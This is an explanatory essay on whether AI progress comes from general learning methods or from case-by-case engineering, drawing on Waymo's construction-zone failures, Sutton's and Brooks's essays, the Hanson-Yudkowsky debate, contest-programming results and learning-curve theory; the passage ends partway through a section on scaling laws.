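# Does AI progress come from one general method or from case-by-case engineering?

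## What the dispute is about

Researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) have long disagreed about where progress comes from. Some hold that a few simple, general methods account for nearly all progress, and that these methods improve everything when developers run them with more data and computing power. Others hold that general methods produce an impressive demonstration, after which progress requires years of engineering on unusual cases, and driverless cars are their standard example. The answer affects forecasts of whether AI systems will get better at everything together as developers scale them up, or mostly at the things people have worked on.

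### A car and some traffic cones

In 2021 a driverless taxi in Chandler, Arizona, stopped as it was about to turn right onto a four-lane road where traffic cones closed off the right-hand lane. The taxi belonged to Waymo, which is owned by Google's parent Alphabet. According to the BBC's *Waymo self-driving taxi confused by traffic cones flees help*, it moved into the open left lane after a few minutes, then shifted again and blocked the whole road. It stayed there when construction workers came to take the cones away. When Waymo's roadside crew arrived, it drove off, stopped at more cones, and drove off again as the crew came near. A human driver eventually took over. The passenger, Joel Johnson, filmed the incident. He defended the company and complained that people were ignoring his 53 other videos in which the car works fine.

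The car's sensors were apparently not at fault. According to a comment under *Waymo Peforms Embarrassingly In Construction Cone Situation*, a post on Brad Templeton's blog, the map was correct and the car had detected the cones and placed them correctly. The software could not interpret them in a usable way, so it asked Waymo's remote staff for help, and Waymo said they gave it wrong guidance. Templeton expects both kinds of error now and then, and mainly blames how badly the car coped once it was in trouble.

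Engineers could fix a self-driving car's trouble with traffic cones in two quite different ways. They could work on cones specifically, by collecting footage of coned-off lanes, training the system on it, adding a rule or two, and rewriting the instructions for remote staff. Or they could build a better general learner, one that has learned enough about roads and people to work out what a row of cones is for, as a visiting driver would in a country with unfamiliar signs.

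Waymo's later history doesn't settle which approach is right. In May 2026, seven of its cars drove between cones into freeway lanes under construction. Waymo's remedy, described in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), a filing with the US road-safety regulator, combined better recognition of construction zones, a higher priority for them over other hazards, lower speeds and more help from remote staff. That November, three Waymo cars entered another closed stretch of freeway, and California barred the company's driverless cars from its freeways, as CBS News reported in *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*. Readers could conclude either that specific fixes aren't enough and the car needs a better general learner, or that repeated failures and fixes are a normal part of the last stage of development.

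### The basic terms

A modern AI system learns most of what it does through *training*, rather than following rules that developers wrote. Developers run examples through a large network of adjustable numbers, measure how far the output is from the one they want, change the numbers slightly to shrink the gap, and repeat this an enormous number of times. In the simplest form of training, every example counts equally, so a type of situation that appears in one example in a million has about a millionth of the total influence on the network.

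An *edge case* is a rare or unusual situation that a system was not built or trained to handle well, such as a fire hose across the lane or a police officer waving cars through a red light. The *long tail* is the set of situations that are each rare but together make up a substantial share of what a system encounters. The name comes from a chart that ranks situations by how common they are, with a tall block of everyday ones at the left and a long, low strip of rare ones to the right.

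Because of the long tail, a system's *average performance* and *worst-case performance* can diverge. Average performance is the share of all situations that the system gets right. Worst-case performance is how well it does on the kind of situation it handles worst. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a fleet of cars meets 100,000 situations a day, of which 90,000 are ordinary and 10,000 belong to 1,000 rare kinds, ten of each. The first release gets 95% of the ordinary situations right. It handles 200 of the rare kinds and always fails at the other 800.

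| Software | Ordinary failures per day | Rare failures per day | Overall success |
|---|---|---|---|
| First release | 4,500 | 8,000 | 87.5% |
| Better on ordinary streets, rare kinds unchanged | 90 | 8,000 | 91.9% |
| The same, after engineers repair 50 rare kinds by hand | 90 | 7,500 | 92.4% |
| The same, but a better learner picks up 400 rare kinds unaided | 90 | 4,000 | 95.9% |

The average rises by more than four points between the first row and the second, but a passenger who runs into one of the 800 broken kinds of situation is no better off than before, and those kinds now cause 99% of the failures. The bottom two rows illustrate the two sides of the dispute. Each hand repair raises the average by a hundredth of a percentage point, while a learner that generalises would do the work of hundreds of repairs at once, if anyone can build one. Worst-case performance is zero in all four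 rows because in each of them at least one kind of situation still fails every time.

A *scaling law* is a measured regularity by which a model's average error falls as data, model size or computing power grows. The best-known ones, for language models, take the form of a *power law*, a relation in which multiplying one quantity by a fixed factor always multiplies the other by a fixed factor:

error = k × C^(−α)

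Here C is the computing power used in training, and k and α are constants that researchers fit to measurements. If α is about 0.1, a tenfold increase in computing leaves roughly 80% of the error, a hundredfold increase leaves 64%, and a thousandfold increase leaves about half. The improvement is steady but requires rapidly growing amounts of computing. Engineers call a tenfold cut in the failure rate one more *nine* of reliability, as in the step from 90% success to 99%. If a car's failures followed this curve, one more nine would require ten billion times as much computing.

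Failures need not follow that curve, though. The language-model laws describe the average error in predicting text, and success at a given task can change faster or slower than that average. The laws alone also don't give an error rate for one rare kind of case.

### Three claims that travel together

People who hope for an elegant general solution to intelligence may have any of three claims in mind:

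- **(a) One method.** One learning method suffices for all tasks.
- **(b) One system.** One trained system will do all tasks.
- **(c) No hand work.** The system becomes reliable without human labour aimed at particular tasks.

Evidence for one of these claims is often poor evidence for another. In the 2010s, for instance, developers used large-scale reinforcement learning (training by trial and error towards a score) to produce programs that played Go, StarCraft and Dota at a very high level. This is decent evidence that one method can work for different games, but not that one system can play them all, since the Go program couldn't play StarCraft.

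The difference between using one method and needing no hand work matters most for this dispute. Suppose a laboratory wants its language model to be good with spreadsheets. It can use reinforcement learning again. The model attempts a task in Excel, an automatic checker scores the result, and the training procedure strengthens whatever led to a high score. The same procedure works unchanged for the messaging program Slack or a web browser. But somebody has to build the practice spreadsheet, invent the tasks and program the checker, and then do the same work again for Slack. A practice task with its automatic score is called a reinforcement learning environment. If reliable performance in each program depends on somebody building environments for that program, then claim (a) is true and claim (c) is false.

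In the February 2026 podcast episode *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, Dwarkesh Patel asked Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, why anyone would build bespoke training environments for Excel or PowerPoint if models were close to learning on the fly as people do. He also raised an objection, which he loosely ascribed to the computer scientist Rich Sutton, that the need for such environments suggests the models lack a core human learning algorithm. (One of the episode's sponsors sold such training tasks.) Amodei answered that developers gather a wide range of environments so that the model will generalise beyond them, not to cover every skill. He compared this with GPT-1 and GPT-2, two early language models from OpenAI. GPT-1 was trained on a narrow range of literary text and its ability carried over badly to other kinds of writing, whereas GPT-2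 was trained on a broad range of web text and its ability did carry over.

This reply is testable. If Amodei is right, practising on forty programs should make a model clearly better at a forty-first for which nobody built anything, whereas the objection implies that the gains should stay close to the programs people chose.

### The positions at their strongest

The general-method view runs from the economist Robin Hanson's 2008 debate with the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky to Sutton's 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson*. Amodei's version is among the strongest. In 2017 he wrote "The Big Blob of Compute Hypothesis", which, as he retold it to Patel, holds that clever new techniques matter little and about seven things matter a lot: computing power, the amount of data, its quality and breadth, the length of training, a goal that can keep scaling, and two technical conditions that keep the arithmetic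 stable. He thinks reinforcement learning is now repeating the history of text prediction, starting with mathematics contests and broadening through code to many other tasks. Applied to the long tail, the argument would be that rare cases are rare combinations of common things. A model that has learned what road crews do, and why people block lanes, wouldn't need training on every arrangement of cones. But "quality and breadth of data" can require any amount of human labour, so Amodei's hypothesis is a strong form of claim (a) and doesn't commit him to claim (c).

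People who favour case-by-case engineering argue that each success exposes new problems that nobody could have listed beforehand. A self-driving car has to keep its lane before it can encounter windblown rubbish, and it has to handle rubbish before it covers enough miles to encounter a fire crew. The software engineer Steve Newman made a related case about AI in general in *AI is Racing Forward* (2024). He imagined a robot that wins Olympic gold in skiing, gymnastics, swimming and climbing. It seems ready to win every event, but it has never faced an opponent or played with teammates, and can't react to either. Testers likewise give AI systems tasks that are easy to set and mark, which are also the easiest to train for, so the results overstate what the systems can do. Newman accepted that progress was astonishingly fast, but he doubted that scale alone would supply all the missing abilities.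 His evidence was o1, a 2024 OpenAI model that needed a new training approach to produce long chains of reasoning.

That example isn't enough to support the case-by-case view. OpenAI did have to invent something, which counts against the idea that scale alone is enough. But the invention was itself a fairly general method, and a person can believe that progress will take several more like it without believing that it will take a thousand separate fixes.

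An intermediate view is that the method is general but applying it is laborious. *Scale, schlep, and systems*, an October 2023 post on the blog Planned Obsolescence, argues that scale improves a model on nearly every test, while "schlep" (Yiddish for a tedious haul) turns the model into something people can rely on. Schlep includes special datasets, fact-checking steps, connections to tools and a lot of ordinary software work. On this account, each makes the other more effective. For example, asking a model to reason step by step takes almost no effort, but it only helped models above a certain size and helped bigger ones more. The post compares a language model to an engine and a product to a car, and notes that a driverless car is more than a big vision network. Thane Ruthenis, who writes on AI forums, made a similar distinction in 2026. In *Thane Ruthenis's Shortform*, he granted that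 larger models are better at practically everything, but doubted that developers can scale models much further much faster. He attributed improvements in data mainly to hiring skilled people to produce examples.

### What each position should lead one to expect

These positions are worth separating only if they lead to different expectations.

| Evidence | General method | Case-by-case engineering | General method, laborious use |
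|---|---|---|---|
| Rare cases that nobody worked on | Fail less with each larger model | Stay broken until someone repairs them | Improve, but not enough to rely on |
| Entry into a new city, program or trade | Cheap once the system works elsewhere | About as costly as the last one | Cheaper each time, never free |
| Human labour per skill | Shrinks towards nothing | Stays level or grows | Shrinks for old skills, moves to harder ones |
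| Different abilities | Rise together | Rise where people put in work | Rise together on tests, unevenly in use |
| A halt to scaling | Progress soon slows | Progress carries on | Products keep improving for years |

Much of the evidence people cite is consistent with every position in the dispute. A rising average score is one example, as the invented fleet showed. A new video of a car stuck among cones is another, because even an excellent general learner will fail somewhere, and in a large enough fleet some of those failures will be filmed. It would be more useful to track one rare kind of case as the model grows and record whether anyone worked on that case in the meantime. Companies have little reason to publish such a record, so outsiders mostly have to infer it.

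Amodei told Patel there was a 90% chance that what he calls a "country of geniuses in a data center" would exist within ten years. His main technical doubt was about work that no checker can score, such as writing a novel or planning a mission to Mars. He would be wrong if models mastered the tasks a checker can score but that ability only ever carried over partly to the rest. He said that substantial carry-over is already visible. Patel thought the emphasis on checkable tasks was a sign of weak generalisation, since people get good at both kinds.

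## The historical record: general methods against hand-built ones

The best-known historical argument for general methods is Rich Sutton's *The Bitter Lesson* (2019). Sutton, a leading researcher in reinforcement learning, reviewed 70 years of AI and concluded that general methods able to use more computing power had beaten everything else by a large margin. He attributed this to the falling price of computing. Researchers tend to plan a project as if their computing power will stay the same, which would make adding human knowledge of the task the main way to improve a program. But vastly more computing becomes available in slightly more time than a project lasts, and methods that can use it then overtake those built on human knowledge. Sutton named two methods that seem to benefit from almost any amount of computing: search, in which a program tries huge numbers of possibilities, and learning.

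### Sutton's four cases and Brooks's reply

Sutton's first example is chess. Most computer chess researchers had tried to give their programs a human understanding of the game, but the program that beat world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 won by examining enormous numbers of possible continuations. The losing researchers objected that brute force wasn't a general strategy and that people don't play that way. The same thing happened in Go about 20 years later, except that the winning programs also learned which positions are good by playing against themselves.

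The other two cases are speech recognition and computer vision. In the 1970s the US defence research agency DARPA sponsored a competition in speech recognition. Some entrants relied on knowledge of words, speech sounds and the human vocal tract. The winners used hidden Markov models, which use statistics to estimate the most probable sequence of sounds behind a recording. Deep learning, the training of networks with many layers, later did better still with even less built-in knowledge. Early vision programs looked for edges, or for simple solid shapes that researchers had chosen in advance, while modern networks learn from examples what to look for.

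Sutton advised researchers to build only methods that can discover the complexity of things like space, objects and minds. He argued that this complexity is endless, so researchers should stop building their own ideas about such things into AI systems.

Six days later the roboticist Rodney Brooks replied in *A Better Lesson* (2019). He thought Sutton's examples were good but that Sutton had counted only one kind of human work. People still designed each network to suit its problem, chose the training procedure, and collected and labelled the examples. Chip designers were building special hardware for particular networks. Brooks thought human ingenuity had moved to these tasks, and that a fair comparison would count all of it, along with the electricity. He noted that the computers in a self-driving car drew about 2,500 watts, compared with 20 for a human brain.

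Brooks's case is strongest in vision. Networks for labelling images relied on *convolution*, which applies the same small filter at every position in the picture, so whatever the network learns about a cat in one corner also holds in the others. People designed this into the networks, and Brooks thought that making a network learn it from scratch would take many orders of magnitude more computing. Sutton didn't dispute that convolution was built in. He wrote that modern networks use "only" convolution and certain related notions, and the two men disagree about how much human design that "only" covers. Convolution is knowledge about images in general, and the same design serves for cats, tumours and traffic cones. A commenter under Brooks's post suggested a good test of whether such design helps, namely that it should rule out wrong answers without ruling out right ones, which convolution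 mostly does and a hand-written description of a cat mostly doesn't.

Brooks's other vision example is closer to the problem of rare cases. A network trained for driving had misclassified a stop sign with some pieces of tape on it as a 45 mph speed limit sign. People don't make that mistake, he argued, because they know that stop signs are red and can recognise red under different lighting. Engineers could build in a stage that corrects for lighting, or collect and label many more images until the network learns to correct for it. Brooks considered the second remedy to be "just as much building knowledge in" as the first. That seems half right, because labelling is human labour and somebody may have to repeat it for the next kind of sign. But a person labelling a photograph "stop sign" doesn't need to know how people recognise red in the shade, which researchers had found so hard to write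 down.

The 1997 chess program also combined a general method, search, with a good deal of chess engineering. Sutton himself mentions that it used special hardware and software and that learning played no big role in it, so most of its judgement about which positions are good had to come from people. Speech recognition fits Brooks's argument less well, since each new generation of recognisers contained less knowledge about speech than the last, though he could still point to the people who made the transcripts.

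His objection that most problems need a specially designed network was plausible in 2019 but is much weaker now. The field has since largely settled on a single design, the *transformer*, for text, images and speech, and an improvement made for one of these tends to help with the others. This also weakens his worry that every new problem would need new chips. But his warning that training was becoming too expensive for individuals and even large university departments has proved correct at the frontier.

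Sutton's history is therefore good evidence that one learning method can work for very different tasks. Brooks's reply does little to weaken that claim, but it does weaken the stronger claim that no task-specific human work remains. Sutton's argument doesn't strictly depend on the stronger claim, although readers often take it from his essay. Language models fit the essay awkwardly. Their training method is as general as Sutton wanted, but they learn from an enormous amount of human writing, and he had asked for systems that discover things for themselves rather than systems that contain what people have discovered.

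### Hanson, Yudkowsky and Cyc

Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky had argued about the same question a decade earlier, as part of a more speculative debate about whether a single AI could improve itself so quickly that it would overtake the rest of the world within weeks, which they called "foom". They debated on the blog Overcoming Bias from June to December 2008 and again in person in 2011, and Yudkowsky's institute published the collected exchange as *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013). Much depended on where mental ability comes from. Yudkowsky credited *architecture*, the general design of a mind, and thought that a few deep insights, perhaps about ten, separated the programs of the day from human-level AI. Hanson credited *content*, meaning accumulated knowledge and thousands of small, fairly specific tools.

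After the live debate, Hanson listed the main arguments in *Debating Yudkowsky*. Yudkowsky had pointed out that humans completely dominate chimpanzees, their close relatives, and that people who are good at one mental task tend to be good at others. Both facts suggest something general in the design of the human brain. Hanson answered that language let humans accumulate culture, which gives large benefits only once there is enough of it, and that abilities could go together for more mundane reasons, such as the brain's overall chemistry. He added that most of the value in economic and technical innovation comes from many small improvements, and that most AI successes come when hardware gets cheap enough to run old methods more vigorously. Sutton said something very similar to this last point eight years later, so the two sides of this debate don't correspond exactly to the two sides of the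 later one.

Hanson gave another reason in a 2016 conversation that Open Philanthropy (2016) summarised. The brain seems to consist of many different modules, and a single task may use a lot of them, so improving any one module does little for the whole. If, to take invented numbers, ten modules each cause a tenth of a system's errors, perfecting one removes only 10% of the errors. This argument is good for systems made of separate modules, but weaker when engineers can replace most of the modules with one trained network, as Waymo later did in going from many models to few. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, he compared intelligence to organisms and industrial economies, which progress through lots of little things even though academics like to reduce them to simple essences.

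Hanson's favourite example of content was Cyc, a project the computer scientist Douglas Lenat started in 1984. Lenat's staff entered common-sense facts and rules by hand in a logical language. Lenat expected that once the system had enough of them, it would start reading ordinary text and running its own experiments. In *I Heart CYC*, a December 2008 post, Hanson found it plausible that, as Lenat argued, architecture is overrated and somebody has to supply the content. He predicted that if knowledge was as important as Lenat thought, serious AI projects would import Cyc's, because machines should be able to use such a tidy database well before they could read what people write. Yudkowsky thought the database contained almost no knowledge. He suggested replacing its English names with meaningless symbols to see what the system could still do.

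Yudkowsky was right about Cyc. According to an essay by Yuxi Liu, quoted in *Obituary for Cyc* (2025), the project had about 30 million assertions after 2,000 person-years and $200 million, but never achieved the breakthrough that Lenat repeatedly predicted. Meanwhile, language models learned to read ordinary text without needing Cyc's database.

Cyc did find some customers. MIT Technology Review's *An AI with 30 Years Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work* (2016) described a system for the Cleveland Clinic that was meant to find patients for clinical studies and show the reasoning behind each choice. Staff still had to add new medical information to the database and build a new way for doctors to query it, so 30 years of accumulated content hadn't removed the need for engineering specific to this application. Chaudhri, Baru and colleagues (2025), in *A Community-driven vision for a new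 Knowledge Resource for AI*, wrote that the goal of a comprehensive knowledge resource like Cyc persists in the field.

### AlphaGo Zero and the score so far

In October 2017 Yudkowsky claimed a much larger victory, after DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, announced a new Go program called AlphaGo Zero. The previous AlphaGo used one network to propose moves and another to judge positions. AlphaGo Zero used a single network, with no hand-made features and no human games to learn from. It played against itself, looked ahead through continuations, and adjusted the network towards the moves that led to wins. It was superhuman after three days and went on to become the strongest version yet. In *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate* (2017), Yudkowsky observed that DeepMind had discarded centuries of human Go knowledge and got a better player. On Hanson's account, the need for such knowledge was supposed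 to prevent rapid progress. Yudkowsky also admitted losing money by betting against the speed of AlphaGo's progress, because reality had turned out more extreme than his own position.

Hanson replied that computer science had always had simple tools that beat people at particular jobs, such as procedures for sorting lists or linear regression for making predictions. He welcomed AlphaGo Zero as another such tool, but argued that programmers solve most real problems by combining many tools, and that managing the resulting complexity becomes the main job. He therefore thought AlphaGo Zero was little evidence about whether a handful of tools would be enough for the whole range of work in an economy.

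Hanson's reply seems too dismissive about Go and about right on everything else. The result showed that human content can be unnecessary even for a game that people had studied for centuries. But Go suits this method unusually well, because the rules are exact, a program can easily play itself millions of times, and every game has a definite winner. For the video game StarCraft, where players can't see everything their opponent does, DeepMind first trained its program on human games.

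People who have gone back over the debate since then disagree about who did better, partly because neither man made many predictions that anyone can mark. These are some of the clearer ones:

| Question | Yudkowsky | Hanson | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is Cyc a promising approach? | No | Yes | Yudkowsky was right |
| Does human-level AI need huge amounts of computing? | No, a 2008 desktop computer might do | Computing power matters more than new designs | Most of the progress since 2012 has relied on far more computing, which favours Hanson |
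| Will improvements spread easily between AI systems? | No, their designs differ too much | Yes, designs will converge | Most developers now use transformers, which favours Hanson |
| Can a good design do without human content? | Largely | No | Yes in Go, not so far in language |

The table understates how many different tasks a single, fairly simple network can now do, which counts in Yudkowsky's favour. It's hard to say how far he predicted this in 2008, and harder to say whether progress came from a few insights or many small ones. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has described GPT-4 as better than GPT-3 in a hundred little ways, but one could also describe GPT-4 as the same basic design with much more computing power.

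In his reply about AlphaGo Zero, Hanson said that the best evidence would come once systems that were both strong and broad existed, because people could then see how complex they were. Language models are now such systems, up to a point. Their design is compact, but the trained network holds hundreds of billions of numbers, full of detail about chemistry, French verbs and tax law. Hanson was right that a broad system needs a vast amount of content, but with Cyc he wrongly thought that people would have to write it in. A general method could collect it from text they had already written for other reasons. It is still unclear whether general methods can acquire content that nobody has written down, which probably includes much of the long tail.

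### A finance model against general ones

Comparisons across decades mix up many causes. Running a specialised system and a general one on the same tasks is a somewhat fairer test.

Bloomberg, the financial data company, built a language model for finance called BloombergGPT in 2023. Its training text included news, regulatory filings, press releases and the company's own data (*A Comprehensive Survey on Integrating Large Language Models with Knowledge-Based Methods*, 2025). The model had about 50 billion adjustable numbers, and *FinGPT* (2023) puts the training cost at $2.67 million. In *Are ChatGPT and GPT-4 General-Purpose Solvers for Financial Text Analytics?* (2023), Li, Chan and colleagues tested OpenAI's general models on publicly available finance tasks, with 0 to 20 worked examples in the prompt. They took BloombergGPT's scores from Bloomberg's paper, and they also included small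 models that other researchers had trained for one task each. The scores below run from 0 to 100 and show accuracy for the question-answering task and F1 for the others. F1 combines the share of the right answers that a model finds with the share of its answers that are right.

| Task | BloombergGPT | GPT-4 | Small model trained for the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge whether news and posts are positive or negative | 75 | 88 | 87 |
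| Classify headlines about commodities | 82 | 86 | 95 |
| Answer a chain of questions about financial figures | 43 | 76 | 61 |
| Find names of people, firms and places in financial agreements | 61 | 57 | 83 |
| Identify how two named things in a company filing are related | no score | 47 | 56 |

GPT-4 beat BloombergGPT on three of the four tasks where both have a score, without special training in finance. Other general models that Li and colleagues listed, including one with 176 billion parameters, scored well below BloombergGPT, with 51 to 53 on the positive-or-negative task and 28 to 36 on the chained questions. Specialising gave Bloomberg an advantage over models like those, but a stronger general model then removed most of that advantage. Li and colleagues thought that size might explain this. Their data can't separate the effect of size from that of better training, and the general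 models may have already seen some of the public test questions.

But the small models won three of the five tasks, each by at least nine points, and GPT-4 only narrowly beat one on a fourth. The best model at finding names was a conditional random field, an older statistical method for tagging words, trained on documents much like the test documents. The same method trained on a general collection of text scored 17, worse than ChatGPT with no examples, so it depended heavily on training text that matched the test. A bank that processes a million nearly identical agreements might still reasonably prefer it.

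These results are also three years old, and developers have since replaced the models several times. The name-finding test had only 98 items, so BloombergGPT's small lead there means little. Any lasting advantage it had would probably have been on the 12 internal tasks Bloomberg tested it on, which outsiders couldn't run.

### Contest strategies written by hand

OpenAI made a more revealing comparison in *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025). The International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI) is a programming contest. In 2024, contestants had ten hours to solve six problems. Each problem is divided into subtasks worth separate points, and a contestant can submit up to 50 programs per problem for automatic marking.

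For that contest, OpenAI took its general reasoning model o1, gave it more reinforcement learning on programming problems, and put a hand-designed strategy around it. The resulting system, o1-ioi, worked like this:

1. Engineers split every problem into its subtasks, and the model wrote 10,000 candidate programs for each subtask.
2. The model also wrote programs that generate random test inputs. The system ran the candidates on these and grouped together the ones whose outputs agreed.
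3. A formula ranked the groups, using a learned score and the candidates' failures on tests. Engineers had tuned its weights on problems from earlier years.
4. The system submitted the best candidate from the best group, starting with the hardest subtasks, until it ran out of submissions.

It scored 213 points out of 600, about the middle of the field. Fifty random picks from the same candidates would have averaged 156, so the strategy added nearly 60 points. When OpenAI later allowed 10,000 submissions per problem and dropped the strategy, the score rose to 362, just above the gold medal line of about 360. The model could evidently already write programs good enough for a gold medal, and the hand-built strategy made up for its inability to identify them.

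OpenAI then gave the same six problems to a version of its next model, o3. Nobody split up the problems or designed a ranking formula. The model wrote 1,024 programs for each problem, and OpenAI submitted the 50 that had used the most computing. The model scored 396, enough for gold within the normal submission limit. During training, it had developed its own way to check a fast program, which was to write a slow but simple one and compare their results.

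The general o1 model reached a rating of 1,673 on the contest website Codeforces. Extra training on programming raised its rating to 1,807, and adding the full hand-designed selection strategy raised it by about 400 points more, to 2,214. An early version of o3 reached 2,724 without the strategy, about 500 points above the specially trained o1 with it.

This is a very clean example of Sutton's pattern, and it took months rather than decades. But OpenAI was evaluating its own models, and the missing strategy was not the only difference between o3 and o1-ioi. o3 also had much more reinforcement learning, and the version that took the olympiad test had more recent training data. OpenAI did not report a result for o3 with the old strategy added, so we don't know whether the strategy had become useless or was only unnecessary for gold. Someone also had to supply the programming problems and automatic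 tests that o3 trained on, as with any reinforcement learning environment.

Other developers kept building contest strategies. In *Scaling Test-Time Compute to Achieve IOI Gold Medal with Open-Weight Models*, Samadi, Ficek and colleagues (2025) got gpt-oss-120b, a freely downloadable model, to a gold-medal score on the 2025 olympiad. They used many of the same techniques: generating masses of candidate programs, grouping them by behaviour, ranking them, and submitting them in rotation. They also pointed out that companies claiming gold medals for their private models often hadn't disclosed their methods, so outsiders can't always tell whether a "general" model won without special help.

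The practice continued in 2026. The pipeline in *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) has the model write 40 programs per round for up to 50 rounds on each subtask, and adds the judge's earlier verdicts to the prompt. It earned a gold-medal score of 439 on the 2025 problems, and 508 when the developers allowed 5,000 attempts instead of 2,000. *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions* (September 2026) also specialises the training for contests, using selected problems, synthetic examples and reinforcement learning, and then refines the answers repeatedly. A medal won this way depends on both the model and the contest-specific engineering, so it doesn't show how much the model contributed. It does suggest that hand-built strategies are still useful for people who want a top result from a weaker or cheaper model.

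### Which cases get counted

Sutton chose his examples after the results were in. His essay covers fields where a general method won, but doesn't list general methods that researchers tried and abandoned, or hand-built software that still does its job. His claim is also about the long run and sets no date, so any hand-built system that survives can be explained as one that more computing hasn't beaten yet. This makes the claim hard to refute and less useful for forecasting than it sounds. When the economist Brad DeLong republished the essay in *HOISTED/CROSSPOST* (2025), he accepted that general methods keep winning but asked for which range of problems this holds.

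The cases share a limitation, which is that they come from fields with clear scores. A game has a winner, a transcript has a count of wrong words, and the olympiad has an automatic judge. Learning programs can use a clear score to improve, and historians can use it to see which method won, so these fields are likely to be overrepresented in any such history. Nearly all of these scores are also averages. A chess program that blundered in one game out of a hundred could still be world champion, but a driverless car that blundered on one trip out of a hundred would quickly be taken off the road. Repeated wins on average performance are therefore good evidence that general methods will keep raising averages, but much weaker evidence that they will reach the very high reliability that tasks like driving require.

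In *How Different AGI Software*, another post about computer Go, Hanson proposed a remedy for the selection problem. He asked people who think AI is unlike other software to assemble a formal dataset of software projects and innovations and show that AI gains come in larger, more general lumps. A commenter offered one small data point from the board game Arimaa. The program that won a long-standing challenge against human players had gained about 400 rating points in its last year. A couple of changes contributed about 80 points each, a few others contributed 25 to 35 each, and many small ones made up the rest.

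## What theory says: universal learners, rare cases and scaling laws

Some mathematical results address how general a method could ever be and how fast its failures on rare cases should shrink as it gets more data. A record of past wins doesn't settle either question. The results are exact, but they concern idealised learners, so their value depends on how closely a real network or street resembles the idealisation.

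### Can a simple program learn to predict everything?

In the 1960s the AI pioneer Ray Solomonoff described an ideal method of prediction, now known as *Solomonoff induction*. It considers programs for a general-purpose computer, written at random by flipping a coin for each bit. Most of these programs produce rubbish, but some print endless zeros and a few print the digits of pi. The method gives every string of bits a probability, which *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity* defines as the chance that the computer's output starts with that string. A particular 10-bit program comes up about once in a thousand attempts and a particular 20-bit program about once in a million, so short programs get much more weight than long ones. To predict the next bit, the method discards every program whose output conflicts with the bits so far and averages the predictions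 of the rest, weighted by their probabilities.

This method quickly learns any pattern that a program can generate. But no computer can carry it out, because it requires knowing what every possible program will eventually print. No general procedure can determine whether a program that has printed nothing for a while will ever print anything more.

Could a program that people can actually run be just as simple and nearly as general? Shane Legg, in *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* (2006), proved that it could not. Legg, who went on to co-found DeepMind, measured the complexity of a sequence by the length of the shortest program that generates it, its *Kolmogorov complexity*, and measured the complexity of a predictor in the same way. A predictor reads the bits so far and guesses the next one. It has learned a sequence if, from some point on, it never guesses wrong again.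 Legg allowed it unlimited time, memory and data. His theorem is:

*If a predictor can learn every sequence of complexity up to n bits, the predictor's own complexity is at least n bits, give or take a fixed constant.*

The proof uses a program that runs any given predictor to get its next guess, prints the opposite bit, feeds that bit back to the predictor, and repeats this forever. The predictor is wrong every time. The program is only a few lines longer than the predictor, so every predictor fails completely on some sequence hardly more complex than itself. A predictor that succeeds on every sequence of complexity up to n bits must therefore be at least about n bits long. Guessing at random doesn't help, since the program can print whichever bit the predictor is less likely to guess.

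Predictors only slightly longer than n bits do exist, but Legg also proved that once n passes some limit, probably around 1,000, no proof can show that any particular program is one of them. He concluded that people would have to develop very general predictors mainly by experiment, which is roughly how they have developed language models.

It is less clear how far the theorem applies to a simple learner that becomes complex through training. The theorem counts only the complexity of the learner's own program and doesn't limit how much of the sequence the program can read, so it still applies to a short program that grows more complex as it reads. Language models differ because developers first train them on a huge amount of text separate from the sequence they will predict. The training program may be short, but if we treat the trained network as the predictor, it is very complex, which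 is consistent with Legg's proof that able predictors must be complex.

The sequences that defeat simple predictors are also unusual. The program in the proof outputs the opposite of whatever the predictor predicts, and driving data isn't generated that way. Legg also proved that one small, fixed predictor learns every sequence whose n-th bit some program can produce in fewer than 2^n steps. Any sequence that defeats this predictor is therefore practically impossible to compute, and unlikely to turn up in driving or spreadsheets. But the predictor itself needs too much computation to be practical. After 100 bits, it runs every program of up to 100 bits for 2^101 steps each, or about 6 × 10^60 steps altogether.

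Legg's theorem is therefore weak evidence against the claim that one learning method suffices for all tasks. A very simple method could in principle learn almost anything people care about. The theorem doesn't show whether it could do so with a practical amount of data and computing, because Legg's definition of learning requires only that the method eventually stop making mistakes.

### How a long tail produces a scaling law

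To study the speed of learning, Hutter (2021), in *Learning Curve Theory*, looked for the simplest learner whose error falls roughly as it does in large networks. His learner sees items one at a time, such as words, each with a label, and memorises the label. If the item comes up again, it answers correctly. If the item is new, it fails. Its error rate is therefore the chance that the next item is new:

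error after n examples = sum over all items of p × (1 − p)^n

An item with frequency p causes an error if it is absent from n examples, which has probability (1 − p)^n, and then appears.

If there are 1,000 equally common items, the error falls exponentially. It is 37% after 1,000 examples, and every 2,300 or so further examples cut it tenfold. Items in real data are seldom equally common. In ordinary text, the most common word occurs about twice as often as the second and three times as often as the third, a pattern called a *Zipf distribution*. In the sample of about 20,000 words that Hutter examined, more than half of the different words appeared only once. *Learning curves in natural and artificial systems* (2026) draws the same contrast for learning in general, between exponential improvement in a uniform environment and power-law improvement in one with a heavy tail of rare situations.

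For example, suppose the k-th most common skill has a frequency proportional to 1/k². The sum 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + ... is about 1.645, so the most common skill accounts for 61% of cases, the second for 15% and the third for 7%. A system that has mastered only the K most common skills fails on about 0.61/K of cases.

| Skills mastered | Cases that still fail | How often the rarest mastered skill comes up |
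|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5.8% | Once in 164 cases |
| 100 | 0.60% | Once in 16,000 cases |
| 1,000 | 0.061% | Once in 1.6 million cases |

Each additional nine needs ten times as many skills. The skills also become a hundred times rarer with each row, so if the system has to see a skill once to learn it, each additional nine needs about a hundred times as much data. In this example, Hutter's formula gives an error close to 0.69/√n after n examples. The system therefore fails in 6.9% of cases after 100 examples, 0.69% after 10,000 and 0.07% after a million.

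The same reasoning works for other tails. If the frequency of the k-th skill is proportional to 1/k^(s+1), where s is a positive number, then

failures left after learning K skills ∝ 1/K^s

failures left after D examples ∝ 1/D^(s/(s+1))

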